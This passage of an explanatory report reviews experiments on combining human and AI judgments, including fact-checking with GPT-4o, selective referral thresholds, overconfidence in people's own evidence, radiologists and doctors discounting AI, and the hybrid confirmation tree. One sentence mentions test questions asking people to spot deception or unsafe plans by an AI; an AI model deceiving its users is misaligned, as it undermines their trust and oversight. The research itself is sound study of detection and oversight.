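In one such setting, Dreyfuss and Hoong (*Calibrated Coarsening*, 2025) asked 150 loan specialists to approve or deny applications. Some saw an AI's probability that the applicant would repay on time. Those who saw only whether that probability was above 50% were 4 points more accurate. The specialists' judgment added no useful information to the AI's, so departing from its recommendation could only lower their accuracy on average, and a plain yes or no led to fewer harmful departures. The fact-checkers did have useful information to add, and they would have lost it by simply following the AI.

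### The assumption behind the predictions

Stage 1 measured how people respond to exact assessments. To predict how they would respond to blurred ones, Agarwal and colleagues had to assume that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability that the AI's message implies, not on how the message is worded. Under this assumption, a person who learns that the assessment is 0.7 does as well as one who learns that it is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9.

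The assumption fails if people and the AI have the same information. If the AI's assessment is 0.5, a person with the same information can only guess, and is right half the time. But suppose the person is told that the AI is completely certain, but not whether its verdict is "true" or "false", and the two are equally likely. This message also implies a probability of 0.5, yet the person will always be right, because they have the information that made the AI certain.

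Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) make this their main objection to the method in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They argue that people and AI usually share some information, and they model people who count that information twice because they treat the AI's advice as independent evidence. In their model, the advice still helps if little is shared. If more is shared, advice from a weak AI makes people less accurate than they would be without it, and only a stronger AI makes up for the double counting. If most of the information is shared, letting a person decide with AI advice is never the best arrangement.

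There is evidence of double counting among professionals. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average, partly because the radiologists treated the predictions as independent of their own reading, even though both were based on the same X-ray. Moehring told Krass that the AI's assessment helped when it was confident but made radiologists less accurate when it was uncertain.

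The assumption was more plausible in the fact-checking experiment. GPT-4o worked from memory while most participants searched the web, so they had less information in common. The correlation between the AI's assessments and those of people who had not seen them was only 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones. Because these correlations weren't zero, Agarwal and colleagues did not expect the assumption to hold exactly, and they used Stage 2 to test whether it held closely enough.

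### The five arrangements

In two of the five arrangements, both familiar, a person judged every statement. Unaided participants knew only that about 65% of the statements in the database were true, while advised participants saw the AI's exact assessment of each one.

A third arrangement, which the researchers called "Stoplight", simplified the AI's advice to three levels. Participants still saw a percentage, but it could only be 24%, 57% or 81%. These were the average assessments for statements that the AI rated likely false, uncertain and likely true, respectively.

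The last two arrangements used selective referral. In one, people received the statements the AI rated between 0.33 and 0.69 and saw its exact assessment. In the other, they received the statements rated between 0.40 and 0.67 and knew only that 57% of these were true. The second range is narrower because people without the exact number do a little worse on statements near the edge. For example, when the AI's assessment is 0.35, the AI is right 65% of the time. A person who sees 0.35 can do slightly better, but a person who sees only the 57% figure is right only 64% of the time, so the AI should decide in the second arrangement.

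Participants in the referral arrangements judged only the referred statements, and the researchers used the AI's known accuracy for the rest. Full delegation needed no participants, because its accuracy is the average of max(x, 1 − x).

| Arrangement | Predicted from stage 1 | Result in stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided human | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Advised human, exact assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Advised human, three-level signal | 73.2% | 72.5% |
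| Selective referral without advice | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Selective referral with advice | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Full delegation | | 73.3% (calculated) |

The next table shows which differences are larger than chance would explain. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference.

| Comparison | Difference in points | p-value |
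|---|---|---|
| Advised human over unaided human | 3.5 | below 0.001 |
| Selective referral with advice over advised human | 2.6 | below 0.001 |
| Selective referral with advice over full delegation | 1.6 | below 0.001 |
| Selective referral with advice over selective referral without it | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| Three-level signal over exact assessment | 0.2 | 0.72 |

AI advice passed the easier test of success by making people more accurate than they were alone, but it did not pass the harder test of making them more accurate than the AI alone. Advised people scored a fraction of a point above the AI in stage 1 and a point below it in stage 2, so it's fairest to call the result a tie. Selective referral achieved complementarity, because it was more accurate than both the AI alone and people with or without its advice.

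Over 1,000 statements, selective referral with advice yields about 16 more correct verdicts than full delegation to the AI, but it takes a lot of people's time. At the speed of the stage 2 participants, people would spend about five and a half hours on the referred statements, or roughly 20 minutes for each additional correct verdict. If advised people decided all 1,000 statements, they would need more than twelve hours and produce no more correct verdicts than the AI alone.

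Combining AI and human assessments in a more sophisticated way offered little further gain. A statistical model that used both the AI's assessments and those of people who had its advice reached 75.3%, hardly more than selective referral.

### Where the predictions missed

All five predictions came within 1.6 points of the results. Three of the differences could easily be due to chance, but the other two are informative.

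Advised people did 1.2 points worse in stage 2 than in stage 1 (p = 0.01), although the arrangement was the same. Participants in stage 2 had more statements to judge and a new set-up after every eight, and they worked slightly faster. The drop doesn't bear on the assumption, which only matters when the arrangement changes, but it does affect how to interpret the advantage of selective referral over advised people. The gap predicted from stage 1 was 1.7 points, and the gap measured in stage 2 was 2.6. Much of the difference comes from the weaker performance of advised people in stage 2, so the smaller figure may be closer to the gap in another group.

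Unaided people did 1.6 points better than predicted (p = 0.02), and here the assumption does seem to have failed. The prediction was based on people who saw an AI assessment of about 65% on statements where the AI really was that unsure. Unaided people also saw 65%, but on a mixture of statements, including many on which the AI was confident, and those were apparently a little easier for people too. The failure was small, since the result was about a quarter of the way from the prediction to 73.5%, which is what unaided people would have scored if they and the AI had known exactly the same things.

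Agarwal and colleagues argue that the violation does not change which arrangement is best. Showing the exact assessment is still the best policy under a weaker assumption, that the spread of possible assessments can matter but making them less precise never helps. Their data do not contradict this assumption.

The table shows where the three-level signal made a difference. It groups the statements by the AI's assessment and compares people who saw the signal with people who didn't.

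| AI's assessment | Signal | Unaided human | Human with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | 24% | 61% | 73% |
| 0.40 to 0.67 | 57% | 64% | About 64% |
| 0.68 and above | 81% | 74% | 78% |

The AI's signal raised people's accuracy by 12 percentage points on statements the AI considered likely false and by 4 points on those it considered likely true. It produced no detectable gain on statements the AI was unsure about. Even with the signal, people were about 3 points less accurate than the AI on the likely false and likely true statements, where the AI's accuracy was 76% and 81% respectively. The signal therefore helped most on statements the AI should have decided alone. When the AI decides those and refers only the rest to people, the signal makes little difference, which is why the two versions of selective referral performed equally well.

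Each participant worked under all five arrangements, so experience with one could have affected the next. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only the first arrangement each person encountered. Selective referral still scored highest, at 75.2% with advice and 75.0% without. However, people with the three-level signal scored 74.3%, compared with 72.1% for those with the exact assessment. These figures use only a fifth of the data, and the gap could be due to chance, but a simple signal might work better than an exact one for people new to the task.

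### Limits of the comparison

All of these scores are less impressive given that anyone could get 65% by always answering "true". Unaided people, with a search engine and a financial incentive, beat that by only 3.5 points. Selective referral, the best arrangement, beat it by 9.5 points, which means it made a little over a quarter fewer mistakes than always answering "true" would.

This makes the unaided human a weak benchmark. Checking a sentence with five facts in less than a minute is hard, and a professional with more time would probably do much better. If so, V would be higher and the AI should refer more claims. The thresholds of 0.33 and 0.69 are specific to these participants, this pace and this mix of statements. An organization that receives mostly false claims would have to recalibrate the AI and measure V again with its own staff.

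The comparison was also unequal, because people could search the web and GPT-4o could not. The 12-point lead that people had at x = 0.5 may therefore be weak evidence about human judgment itself. The restriction was realistic in 2024, when web search for GPT-4o was not yet fully available, but it no longer is. When Agarwal and colleagues redid the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model with web access, most of the benefit of involving people disappeared.

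The statements also did not resemble the misinformation that professional fact-checkers deal with. Aly and colleagues acknowledge that their claims leave out cherry-picking, in which someone takes true facts out of context to create a false impression. A system or person good at catching a wrong pen name might be poor at catching cherry-picking.

Finally, the statements were politically neutral, so participants had little reason to resist a correct assessment. Political news may be different. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) reports a randomized experiment in which a language model correctly identified 90% of false political headlines. Seeing its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, but seeing fact-checks written by humans did. The experiment measured what people believed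 and would share, and did not ask them to give verdicts on behalf of others. Still, it suggests that the 3.5 points people gained from AI advice on Wikipedia facts may shrink or disappear when they care about the answer.

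## Why do people who see a good AI assessment still decide worse than the AI?

When GPT-4o was confident about a statement, participants in the fact-checking experiment were about 3 points less accurate than the AI, even though they could see its assessment and could have matched its accuracy by copying its verdicts.

People who see a good AI assessment and still decide worse than the AI probably trust their own information too much, trust the AI too little, or work less hard once they have seen its assessment. People who underrate the AI need to learn how often it is right, and those who overrate their own hunches need to see how often they have been wrong. If people stop looking for evidence, it might be better to hide the AI's assessment until they have looked.

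Accuracy alone doesn't show whether people overrate their own evidence or underrate the AI. Agarwal and colleagues point out that either mistake on its own could produce the same accuracy curve.

### How many errors come from misusing the evidence?

Agarwal and colleagues first estimated the total loss in accuracy using their "optimal classifier", the statistical model that was right 75.3% of the time. For each statement, the model uses the AI's assessment and the probability that an advised participant entered to estimate how often statements with that pair of numbers are true. It gives the verdict "true" if the estimate is above 50%.

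The participants whose answers the classifier used were wrong on 26.7% of statements, averaged over both stages. The classifier avoided 2.1 percentage points of that error, so at least 7.7% of the participants' errors came from combining the evidence badly.

The 75.3% figure is a minimum because participants had all the information the classifier used and possibly more. They had the AI's number and their own answer, and they had also read web pages whose content a single probability can't convey. Someone who used all of this information perfectly might do better. But many of the remaining errors probably happened because neither the participant nor the AI had found the relevant fact.

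The benchmark also suggests that asking people for their own probabilities and letting a formula make the final call would hardly beat selective referral. The classifier did no better than the AI alone when the AI was confident, and no better than the advised person when the AI was unsure. Such a system would also need a person's answer on every statement.

People might not report honestly to such a system either, because if they knew a formula would discount their answers, they could exaggerate to get their way. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this, or longer exchanges in which a person and an AI respond to each other. Their classifier used answers that people gave after seeing the AI's assessment, so answers given beforehand might be more useful.

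### Separating overconfidence from neglect of the AI

To separate the causes, Agarwal and colleagues compared participants with an imaginary person who follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence. Participants are overconfident if they change their answers more in response to their own evidence than this person would, and they neglect the AI if they change their answers less in response to its assessment.

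Participants showed signs of overconfidence in stage 1. Statements they rated 0%, meaning certainly false, were true 29% of the time, and statements they rated 100% were false 16% of the time. Wrong reference labels probably explain some of these cases, but the mismatch was worst among people who had not consulted an outside source.

But these participants had seen the AI's assessment, so their extreme answers could have come from misreading it rather than from trusting themselves. To rule that out, the researchers needed to know what evidence people had of their own, which nobody can observe directly.

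The researchers used the unaided participants in stage 2 to infer what probability a person's own evidence justified. These participants all saw the same number, so their answers differed only because of what they knew or had found. Suppose that when they entered 20%, the statement was true 45% of the time. Their evidence then justified a probability of 45%, even though they entered 20%.

The researchers assumed that advised participants had found evidence as good as that of unaided participants who made the same effort. They measured effort by time spent, clicks on the search link and reported use of outside sources. For each AI assessment, they matched evidence to answers by rank. For example, they assumed that the tenth of participants with the strongest evidence against a statement were the tenth who entered the lowest probabilities. This let them estimate what a typical participant answers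 for any combination of AI assessment and personal evidence.

Participants gave far too much weight to their own evidence, but roughly the right weight to the AI's assessment. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how accurate people would be if they corrected one bias but not the other.

| What people correct | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neglect of the AI | 0.1 points |
| Overconfidence in their own evidence | 1.7 points |
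| Everything, by following Bayes' rule | 2.2 points |

Overconfidence therefore explains most of the loss. Participants took the AI about as seriously as they should have, but took themselves too seriously.

This analysis is less reliable than the comparison of the five arrangements, because the researchers did not preregister it and it needs more assumptions. It assumes that all participants combine evidence in the same way, and that the AI's number affects what they find only by changing how hard they look. If someone who sees "90% true" searches for as long as usual but looks only for confirming evidence, the analysis would wrongly attribute the effect to how they use evidence rather than to what they found.

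### An example in log odds

A simpler version of the model shows how overconfidence produces a wrong verdict. It uses log odds, a way of writing probabilities that turns Bayes' rule into addition. The log odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when p is 50%, positive when p is higher and negative when p is lower.

When Agarwal and colleagues fitted this model to their data, they got

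log odds of the answer = 0.8 × log odds of the AI's assessment + 1.6 × log odds of the person's own evidence.

If the AI's assessment and the person's evidence are independent, Bayes' rule adds their log odds, each with a weight of 1, and subtracts the log odds of the base rate (65.4% of statements are true). Both sources already reflect the base rate, so adding them without the subtraction would count it twice.

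Suppose the AI rates a statement 25% likely to be true, while the person's own evidence justifies 70%. The log odds are −1.10 for the AI, 0.85 for the person and 0.64 for the base rate.

| | Calculation | Log odds | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical participant | 0.8 × (−1.10) + 1.6 × 0.85 | 0.48 | 62% | True |
| Bayes' rule | −1.10 + 0.85 − 0.64 | −0.89 | 29% | False |

The person overrules the AI even though the evidence as a whole favors the AI's verdict. Giving the AI its full weight of 1 would not change that, since the answer would still be 56%. Reducing the weight on the person's own evidence to 1 would lower the answer to 49%, just enough to change the verdict to "false". Most of the remaining difference between 49% and 29% comes from counting the base rate twice.

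The same thing can happen in the other direction. If the AI's assessment is 90% and the person's evidence justifies 20%, the formula gives 39% and the verdict "false", while Bayes' rule gives 54% and "true". But nobody in the experiment had evidence that strong. Participants' own evidence, properly calibrated, justified probabilities between roughly 38% and 82%. Even when they found the strongest evidence against a statement, it still had more than a one-in-three chance of being true, which is why treating that evidence as proof reduced accuracy so much.

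One possible remedy is to exaggerate the AI's assessment so that it outweighs people's misplaced confidence. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the effect of showing 100% whenever the true assessment was at least 75%, and 0% whenever it was 32% or lower, with smaller distortions in between. If people kept responding as they did in stage 1, their accuracy would rise from 73.5% to 74.7%. Once they learned what the exaggerated numbers meant, it would fall to 73.3%, because they could no longer tell a fairly confident assessment from a very confident one. Teaching people to discount their own evidence would avoid this problem, but the researchers did not test it.

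### Do people stop trying?

Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident. In stage 1, they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its assessment was 50%. They were also less likely to click the search link or use an outside source.

Part of that difference could arise because statements that are easy for the AI are also easy for people. A better test is to compare people who saw the AI's assessment in stage 2 with people who didn't. Those who saw it spent about 45 seconds on a statement, compared with 48 for those who didn't, and 63% used outside sources, compared with 69%.

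The table shows how seeing the assessment changed the time people spent and the quality of their own evidence. The last column is the estimated change in how often people would be right if they relied on that evidence alone.

| AI's assessment | Change in time | Change in accuracy of own evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | −4.4 seconds | −2.7 points |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | −1.0 seconds | +0.2 points |
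| Above 0.75 | −7.0 seconds | −0.3 points |
| All statements | −3.7 seconds | −0.1 points |

Only the 2.7-point loss is larger than chance would readily explain. It affects few statements, because GPT-4o seldom gave an assessment below 0.25. GPT-4o's own verdict was usually right on these statements, so people could have made up for weaker evidence by relying on the AI more.

Spending less effort on these statements can be sensible, because if the AI is right 95% of the time, another minute of searching will rarely improve the verdict. People do worse when they search less but still trust their own opinion over the AI's.

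In other jobs, the loss of effort may matter more. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment with recruiters in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found that more precise AI assessments reduced effort by nearly 40%. The recruiters were more accurate overall when the AI was less precise. The fact-checkers may have kept working because they earned a bonus for every correct verdict and could open a search engine with one click.

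### Why did radiologists make a different mistake?

Professional radiologists also failed to make full use of an AI, but apparently because they gave it too little weight. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 227 radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. Judged against the averaged opinion of five chest specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's.

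The researchers measured how the radiologists weighed the AI's predictions using 68 who judged the same X-rays with and without them. For 33 of these radiologists, at least two weeks passed between readings so that they would forget the earlier one. The readings without AI recorded each radiologist's own opinion, so the researchers did not have to infer it by matching ranks.

In the best-fitting model, radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the AI's prediction a weight of only 0.26, when the correct weight for both was 1. When the AI's prediction should have led them to multiply the odds of disease by 9, they multiplied them by only about 1.8.

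Radiologists also double-counted what the X-ray showed, so the AI's prediction could move them in the wrong direction. Suppose a condition is present in 20% of patients, a radiologist puts its probability at 70% after seeing the X-ray, and the AI then gives 40%. If the radiologist treats the AI's prediction as independent evidence, it seems to support the diagnosis because 40% is above the base rate. But the AI examined the same image and gave a much lower probability than the radiologist, which may be a reason to lower the estimate. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that ignoring this overlap in evidence pointed radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of their assessments.

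Reduced effort can't explain why the predictions failed to help on average, since they made radiologists about 4% slower.

To explain the difference between the two groups, Agarwal and colleagues conjecture that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves but are more open to advice. If this is right, professional fact-checkers would also depart from a good AI's assessment too often, but evidence of the AI's track record would help them more than reminders of their own mistakes.

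A survey experiment with Danish doctors supports the part about distrust. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 primary care physicians descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the probability of a bacterial infection before and after seeing a test result. Some learned that the result came from a urine dipstick, a cheap test they use routinely, and others that it came from an AI tool. The two were equally accurate, but physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI result. About a third largely ignored that result.

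For both tools, a negative result was more informative than a positive one. The physicians allowed for this with the dipstick but not with the AI, so they were not rejecting all outside evidence. Many said they did not understand how the AI turned data into a diagnosis. Those who ignored it worked in clinics that used less technology, but otherwise practiced and prescribed much like their colleagues. Huang and colleagues' findings therefore suggest that unfamiliarity is a better explanation than professional pride. The AI tool and the patients were hypothetical, though, and doctors might respond differently to a system they had used for months.

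How much experts gain from AI may also depend on how well they know their own abilities. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Daniel Martin, which found that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from the AI. Experience and skill did not reliably predict who would gain.

The conjecture is still untested because the experiments differ in much more than expertise. For example, the fact-checkers got feedback after every statement and had less information in common with the AI. A proper test would give amateurs and professionals the same claims, AI and feedback.

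### When the verdict is an accusation

People may also reject an AI's verdict because accepting it would mean accusing someone of lying. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* with 373 people recruited through Prolific. Each participant judged ten personal stories about surgery, a car accident or a missed deadline at work, some of which contained lies. Participants also read on screen why the writer might have lied, for example to get more money from an insurer.

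Participants saw each story next to a judgment from a supposed AI lie detector, on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly truthful), and gave their own verdicts on the same scale. The detector did not exist, and the researchers generated its judgments so that they were right 89% of the time for one randomly chosen group and 54% for the other. They told each group its detector's accuracy rate. Participants received a fixed payment, with no bonus for accuracy.

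Loconte and colleagues scored the answers by AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true story gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing gives 0.50. The accurate detector had an AUC of 0.90, but people who saw its judgments reached only 0.76. The poor detector scored 0.54 and people who saw its judgments scored 0.57, a difference that could be due to chance. Loconte and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment in which an algorithm was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule or adjust its judgments.

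Participants were most resistant to the detector's judgments that someone was lying. In the group with the accurate detector, they adjusted its "lie" judgments an average of 17 points toward "truthful", but its "truthful" judgments only about 3 points toward "lie". They adjusted the "lie" judgments further when the detector was more confident.

That last result could arise simply because people give the AI too little weight, even if its confidence didn't put them off. Someone who ignored the AI and answered +10 every time would end up 15 points from a hesitant accusation of −5 and 55 points from a confident one of −45. The drop from 0.90 to 0.76 is better evidence that people did worse by departing from the AI's judgments.

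Loconte and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that people overestimate their ability to spot lies. Earlier research found that lay people do so at about chance level. Participants who believed they were better than the detector departed further from its assessments (a correlation of 0.34). Even in the group with the accurate detector, the average participant rated their own performance slightly above the AI's.

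The other explanation comes from truth-default theory, which holds that people assume others are honest unless they have a strong reason for suspicion. Even an extreme number on a slider doesn't give them such a reason, and false accusations cause social harm. Someone who thinks accusing an honest person is worse than believing a liar should demand more evidence before answering "lie", even if this makes them less accurate.

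The experiment can't tell us whether people were sensibly reluctant to accuse or simply judged badly, because neither kind of mistake had consequences. Reluctance is less likely to explain the worse decisions in the fact-checking experiment, where the statements were mostly neutral facts from Wikipedia and participants earned 35 cents for a correct answer, whether it was "true" or "false".

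## Can a rule that combines human and AI verdicts beat the AI alone?

People often misuse an AI's verdict when they see it, so one remedy is to have people and the AI judge separately and combine their verdicts with a fixed rule. Selective referral can do this by sending people the claims the AI is unsure about and hiding its output. It beats the AI alone if people are more accurate than the AI on those claims. Under another rule, a person and the AI judge every claim separately, and a second person decides when they disagree. This beats the AI alone if, when both people disagree with the AI, they are right more often than not.

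### What selective referral gains

Selective referral and full delegation give the same verdicts on the claims the AI keeps. They differ only on the referred claims, where people's accuracy replaces the AI's. Therefore

gain over full delegation = share of claims referred × (people's accuracy on referred claims − AI's accuracy on referred claims).

People need to beat the AI only on the claims it refers to them, so they can still raise its score even if they are much less accurate overall. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI referred about 45% of the statements, and people beat it on those by a little under 4 points, for a gain of 1.6 points. Jain and colleagues achieved the same gain by referring a third as many claims, on which people's lead was three times as large.

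Their 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The AI that checked them was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with web search, which the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. In the first experiment, 475 raters checked the same sentences online without seeing the AI's output. Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average.

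The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences, the average rater on 75.1%, and a majority vote of the raters on 80.6%. (An appendix to the paper gives 84.7% for the majority vote, without explaining the difference.)

Jain and colleagues referred a sentence to people if the AI's confidence, measured by agreement among its 50 samples, was 0.62 or lower. On average, about 33 samples were valid, so at least 13 had to contradict the majority for a referral.

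The table shows the accuracy on each side of this threshold. The figures for the confident sentences follow from the other two rows.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI alone | Majority vote of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The AI referred 280 of 1,918 sentences (14.6%) to people, who were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on those sentences. The formula gives an overall gain of 0.146 × 10.8 = 1.6 points, which matches the gain implied by the 89.3% accuracy that Jain and colleagues report for selective referral. That is about 30 more correct verdicts than if the AI had decided every sentence.

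People's accuracy was 11 points lower on the sentences that were hard for the AI than on the rest. The AI's accuracy fell more, by 32 points, which is why referring those sentences to people is worthwhile.

Selective referral cannot correct the AI's confident mistakes, because no person sees them. Roughly 125 of the AI's approximately 236 mistakes were on sentences above the confidence threshold. Even if people had judged every referred sentence correctly, the overall score would have risen only to 93.5%.

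### How dependable is the gain?

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing how well each one worked on these same sentences. They acknowledge that this is a key limitation, because the best of many thresholds will usually look a little better than it is. The gain was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but the test doesn't correct for how the threshold was chosen. Reassuringly, a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the result doesn't depend on one specific threshold.

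The gain also depends on who rates the referred sentences. Jain and colleagues ran further rounds with raters from the same pool, and the formula converts each group's accuracy on the 280 sentences into a gain. The table's entry for the majority vote of practiced raters is calculated backward from the reported overall score of 90.3%.

| Unaided people who judge the 280 sentences | Accuracy on them | Gain over the AI alone |
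|---|---|---|
| One rater, second round | 67.3% | 1.0 points |
| One rater who can earn a bonus | 68.9% | 1.2 points |
| Majority vote, first round | 71.3% | 1.6 points |
| One practiced rater, later round | 74.1% | 2.0 points |
| Majority vote of practiced raters | about 78% | 2.6 points |

The bonus doubled the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% of their verdicts right, but it made no significant difference to overall accuracy. Practice seems to have helped more. The later raters had done more fact-checking, in this project and for other teams, and one of them was more accurate than a majority vote in the first round. Some may also have seen the same sentences before, which would exaggerate the improvement. Because the later round reused those sentences, it tests the threshold only on new verdicts.

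A majority vote takes a lot of rater time. At 5.5 ratings per sentence and about 25 ratings an hour, the first-round raters needed roughly 61 hours for the 280 referred sentences, or two hours for each additional correct verdict. One practiced rater per sentence would take about 22 hours at the later round's average pace, or a little over half an hour for each additional correct verdict. Training raters may therefore be a better use of time than collecting more votes. Showing raters some of the AI's evidence also helped in one round, bringing the overall score to 91.3%.

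A stricter test sets the threshold on one group of items and measures the gain on another. When Xu and colleagues did this on a wider range of tasks, selective referral gained only 0.4 points. In the newest and largest test, Shi and colleagues found no average gain.

Shi and colleagues collected verdicts from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Some questions tested factual knowledge or reasoning, while others asked people to spot bias, unsafe plans or deception by an AI. The majority vote of three unaided people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The majority vote was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. A perfect rule for choosing between them would have been right 78.0% of the time.

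The researchers tried several practical rules. One compared the AI's confidence with a threshold, another took the answer of the more confident side, human or AI, and a third used both confidence scores to predict which side was right. They tested these rules in 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average score was 0.3 points below that of whichever side did better alone.

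The main difficulty was that confidence did not predict well enough who was right. If one correct and one incorrect answer are picked at random, Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for the correct one 73% of the time. The figure is 68% for Google's Gemini and 64% for agreement among the people, while chance would give 50%. Calibration cannot do much about this because it changes the confidence scores but mostly preserves their order.

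Shi and colleagues also had an AI read each question and predict whether people or the model would do better. This method caught more of the model's mistakes than one of the confidence measures did, but it also replaced more correct answers with wrong ones.

These results do not refute the gain Jain and colleagues found. Only two of the eight datasets tested factual knowledge. Shi and colleagues also set each threshold on a mixture of tasks, whereas a fact-checking organization could set one for its own claims. Shi and colleagues then compared each rule with whichever side, human or AI, turned out to do better, which is a demanding standard. But the results show that selective referral can fail even when people and the AI make many different mistakes. Anyone using it should first test the threshold on claims not used to choose it.

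### Letting a second person break the tie

The hybrid confirmation tree is a rule that needs no confidence score. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analyze it mathematically and test it on existing data in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. A person and the AI judge the claim without seeing each other's verdict. If they agree, their verdict stands. If they disagree, a second person, also unaided, makes the final call.

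At least one person therefore agrees with every final verdict, which may matter where the law or public opinion rules out leaving the decision entirely to AI. The tree always needs at least one human verdict per claim, which takes human effort but also lets people correct the AI's confident mistakes.

Suppose each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. The final verdict can be right in three ways.

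| First person | AI | Second person | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Not needed | h × a |
| Right | Wrong | Right | h × (1 − a) × h |
| Wrong | Right | Right | (1 − h) × a × h |

Adding these up gives

accuracy of the tree = h² + 2h(1 − h)a.

If people are right 75% of the time and the AI 85% of the time, the tree is right 88% of the time, better than either alone. The person and the AI disagree on 32.5% of the claims, which then need a second human verdict, so the tree uses an average of 1.325 human verdicts per claim.

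To see when the tree beats the AI, notice that its verdict differs from the AI's only if both people contradict the AI. This corrects a mistake if both people are right, which happens with probability h²(1 − a). It introduces a mistake if both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − h)²a. The tree comes out ahead if the first probability is larger, which means

a < h² / (h² + (1 − h)²).

The right-hand side is the probability that two people are right when they agree. If each person is right 75% of the time, the tree beats any AI that is less than 90% accurate. The limit falls to about 84% if each person is right 70% of the time, and to 69% if each is right 60% of the time. People can therefore improve on an AI that is much more accurate than any one of them, but not if the people are only slightly better than chance.

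A more accurate second person raises the limit. Odds here are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. For two people to improve on the AI, their odds multiplied together must exceed the AI's odds. Someone who is right 70% of the time has odds of 2.33, and an expert who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9. Their product is 21, so this pair can improve on an AI that is up to about 95% accurate. The expert would only have to judge the disputed claims.

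### What happens when people make the same mistakes?

These limits are too optimistic because people's errors are not independent. In the ratings that Jain and colleagues collected, raters were right 75.1% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote of five would be right about 90% of the time. The actual figure was 80.6%, or 84.7% according to the appendix, so the same sentences must have misled many raters.

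Berger and colleagues model such shared errors as copying. On some share of the claims, the second person or the AI repeats the first person's verdict, and on the rest they judge independently. The copying represents situations such as two people finding the same misleading web page and therefore giving the same wrong verdict. The table applies this model to people who are right 75% of the time.

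| Second person copies the first | AI copies the first person | Tree beats the AI if the AI's accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | 90% |
| On 40% of claims | Never | 82% |
| Never | On 40% of claims | 84% |
| On 40% of claims | On 40% of claims | 79% |

If the second person always repeated the first person's verdict, the tree would always return that verdict, and the limit would fall to 75%. In this model, the tree could then beat only an AI that is worse than a single person. Heavily shared information has a similar effect in Amin and colleagues' model of advised humans, where delegating fully to the AI then becomes best as soon as the AI is more capable than the person.

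The effect appears to be large in practice. Berger and colleagues applied the tree to six existing datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. The tree was 2 to 10 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human verdicts. But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree on all six, even on the rearrest cases, where the AI was only slightly better than people. The correlations in each dataset were high enough for the model to predict this outcome.

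Replacing one of the three human voters with an AI helped so much because, in five of the six datasets, people's verdicts were more correlated with each other's than with the AI's. By the same logic, replacing people with a second AI may not help. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini, but only 0.41 between the errors of people and a model. People were not more accurate, but they were the more useful second opinion. A perfect rule for choosing between people and one of the models would have scored 78% to 79%, compared with 75% for choosing between the two models.

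### Is the tree better than giving people advice?

An organization that must keep people involved may be choosing between the tree and a person advised by AI, rather than between the tree and full delegation to AI. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared the tree with advised humans using ten datasets from earlier experiments, with more than 41,000 human verdicts. Four datasets were medical, three involved online reviews, and the others covered deepfakes, criminal rearrest and political headlines.

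The researchers simulated the tree using verdicts that people had given without AI advice. For each case, they formed every possible pair of people and calculated what the tree would have decided. They compared the results with the verdicts of people who had seen the AI's advice.

The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, with a pooled advantage of 4.45 points. It used 1.20 to 1.49 human verdicts per case, compared with one for an advised human, so part of its advantage may come from consulting a second person. Berger and colleagues did not test whether two advised people would have done as well.

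The rest of the advantage comes from cases where the person and the AI disagreed. In about 21% of cases, the AI was right and the person was wrong. Advised people switched to the AI's verdict in only 34% of these cases, whereas a second person in the tree sided with the AI in 71%. In another 13% of cases, the AI was wrong and the person was right. Advised people kept their correct verdict in 80% of these, but the second person in the tree rejected the AI's mistake in only 47%.

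The table converts these rates into correct verdicts per 100 cases. It leaves out the 66 cases in which the person and the AI agreed, because all three arrangements give the same verdict there.

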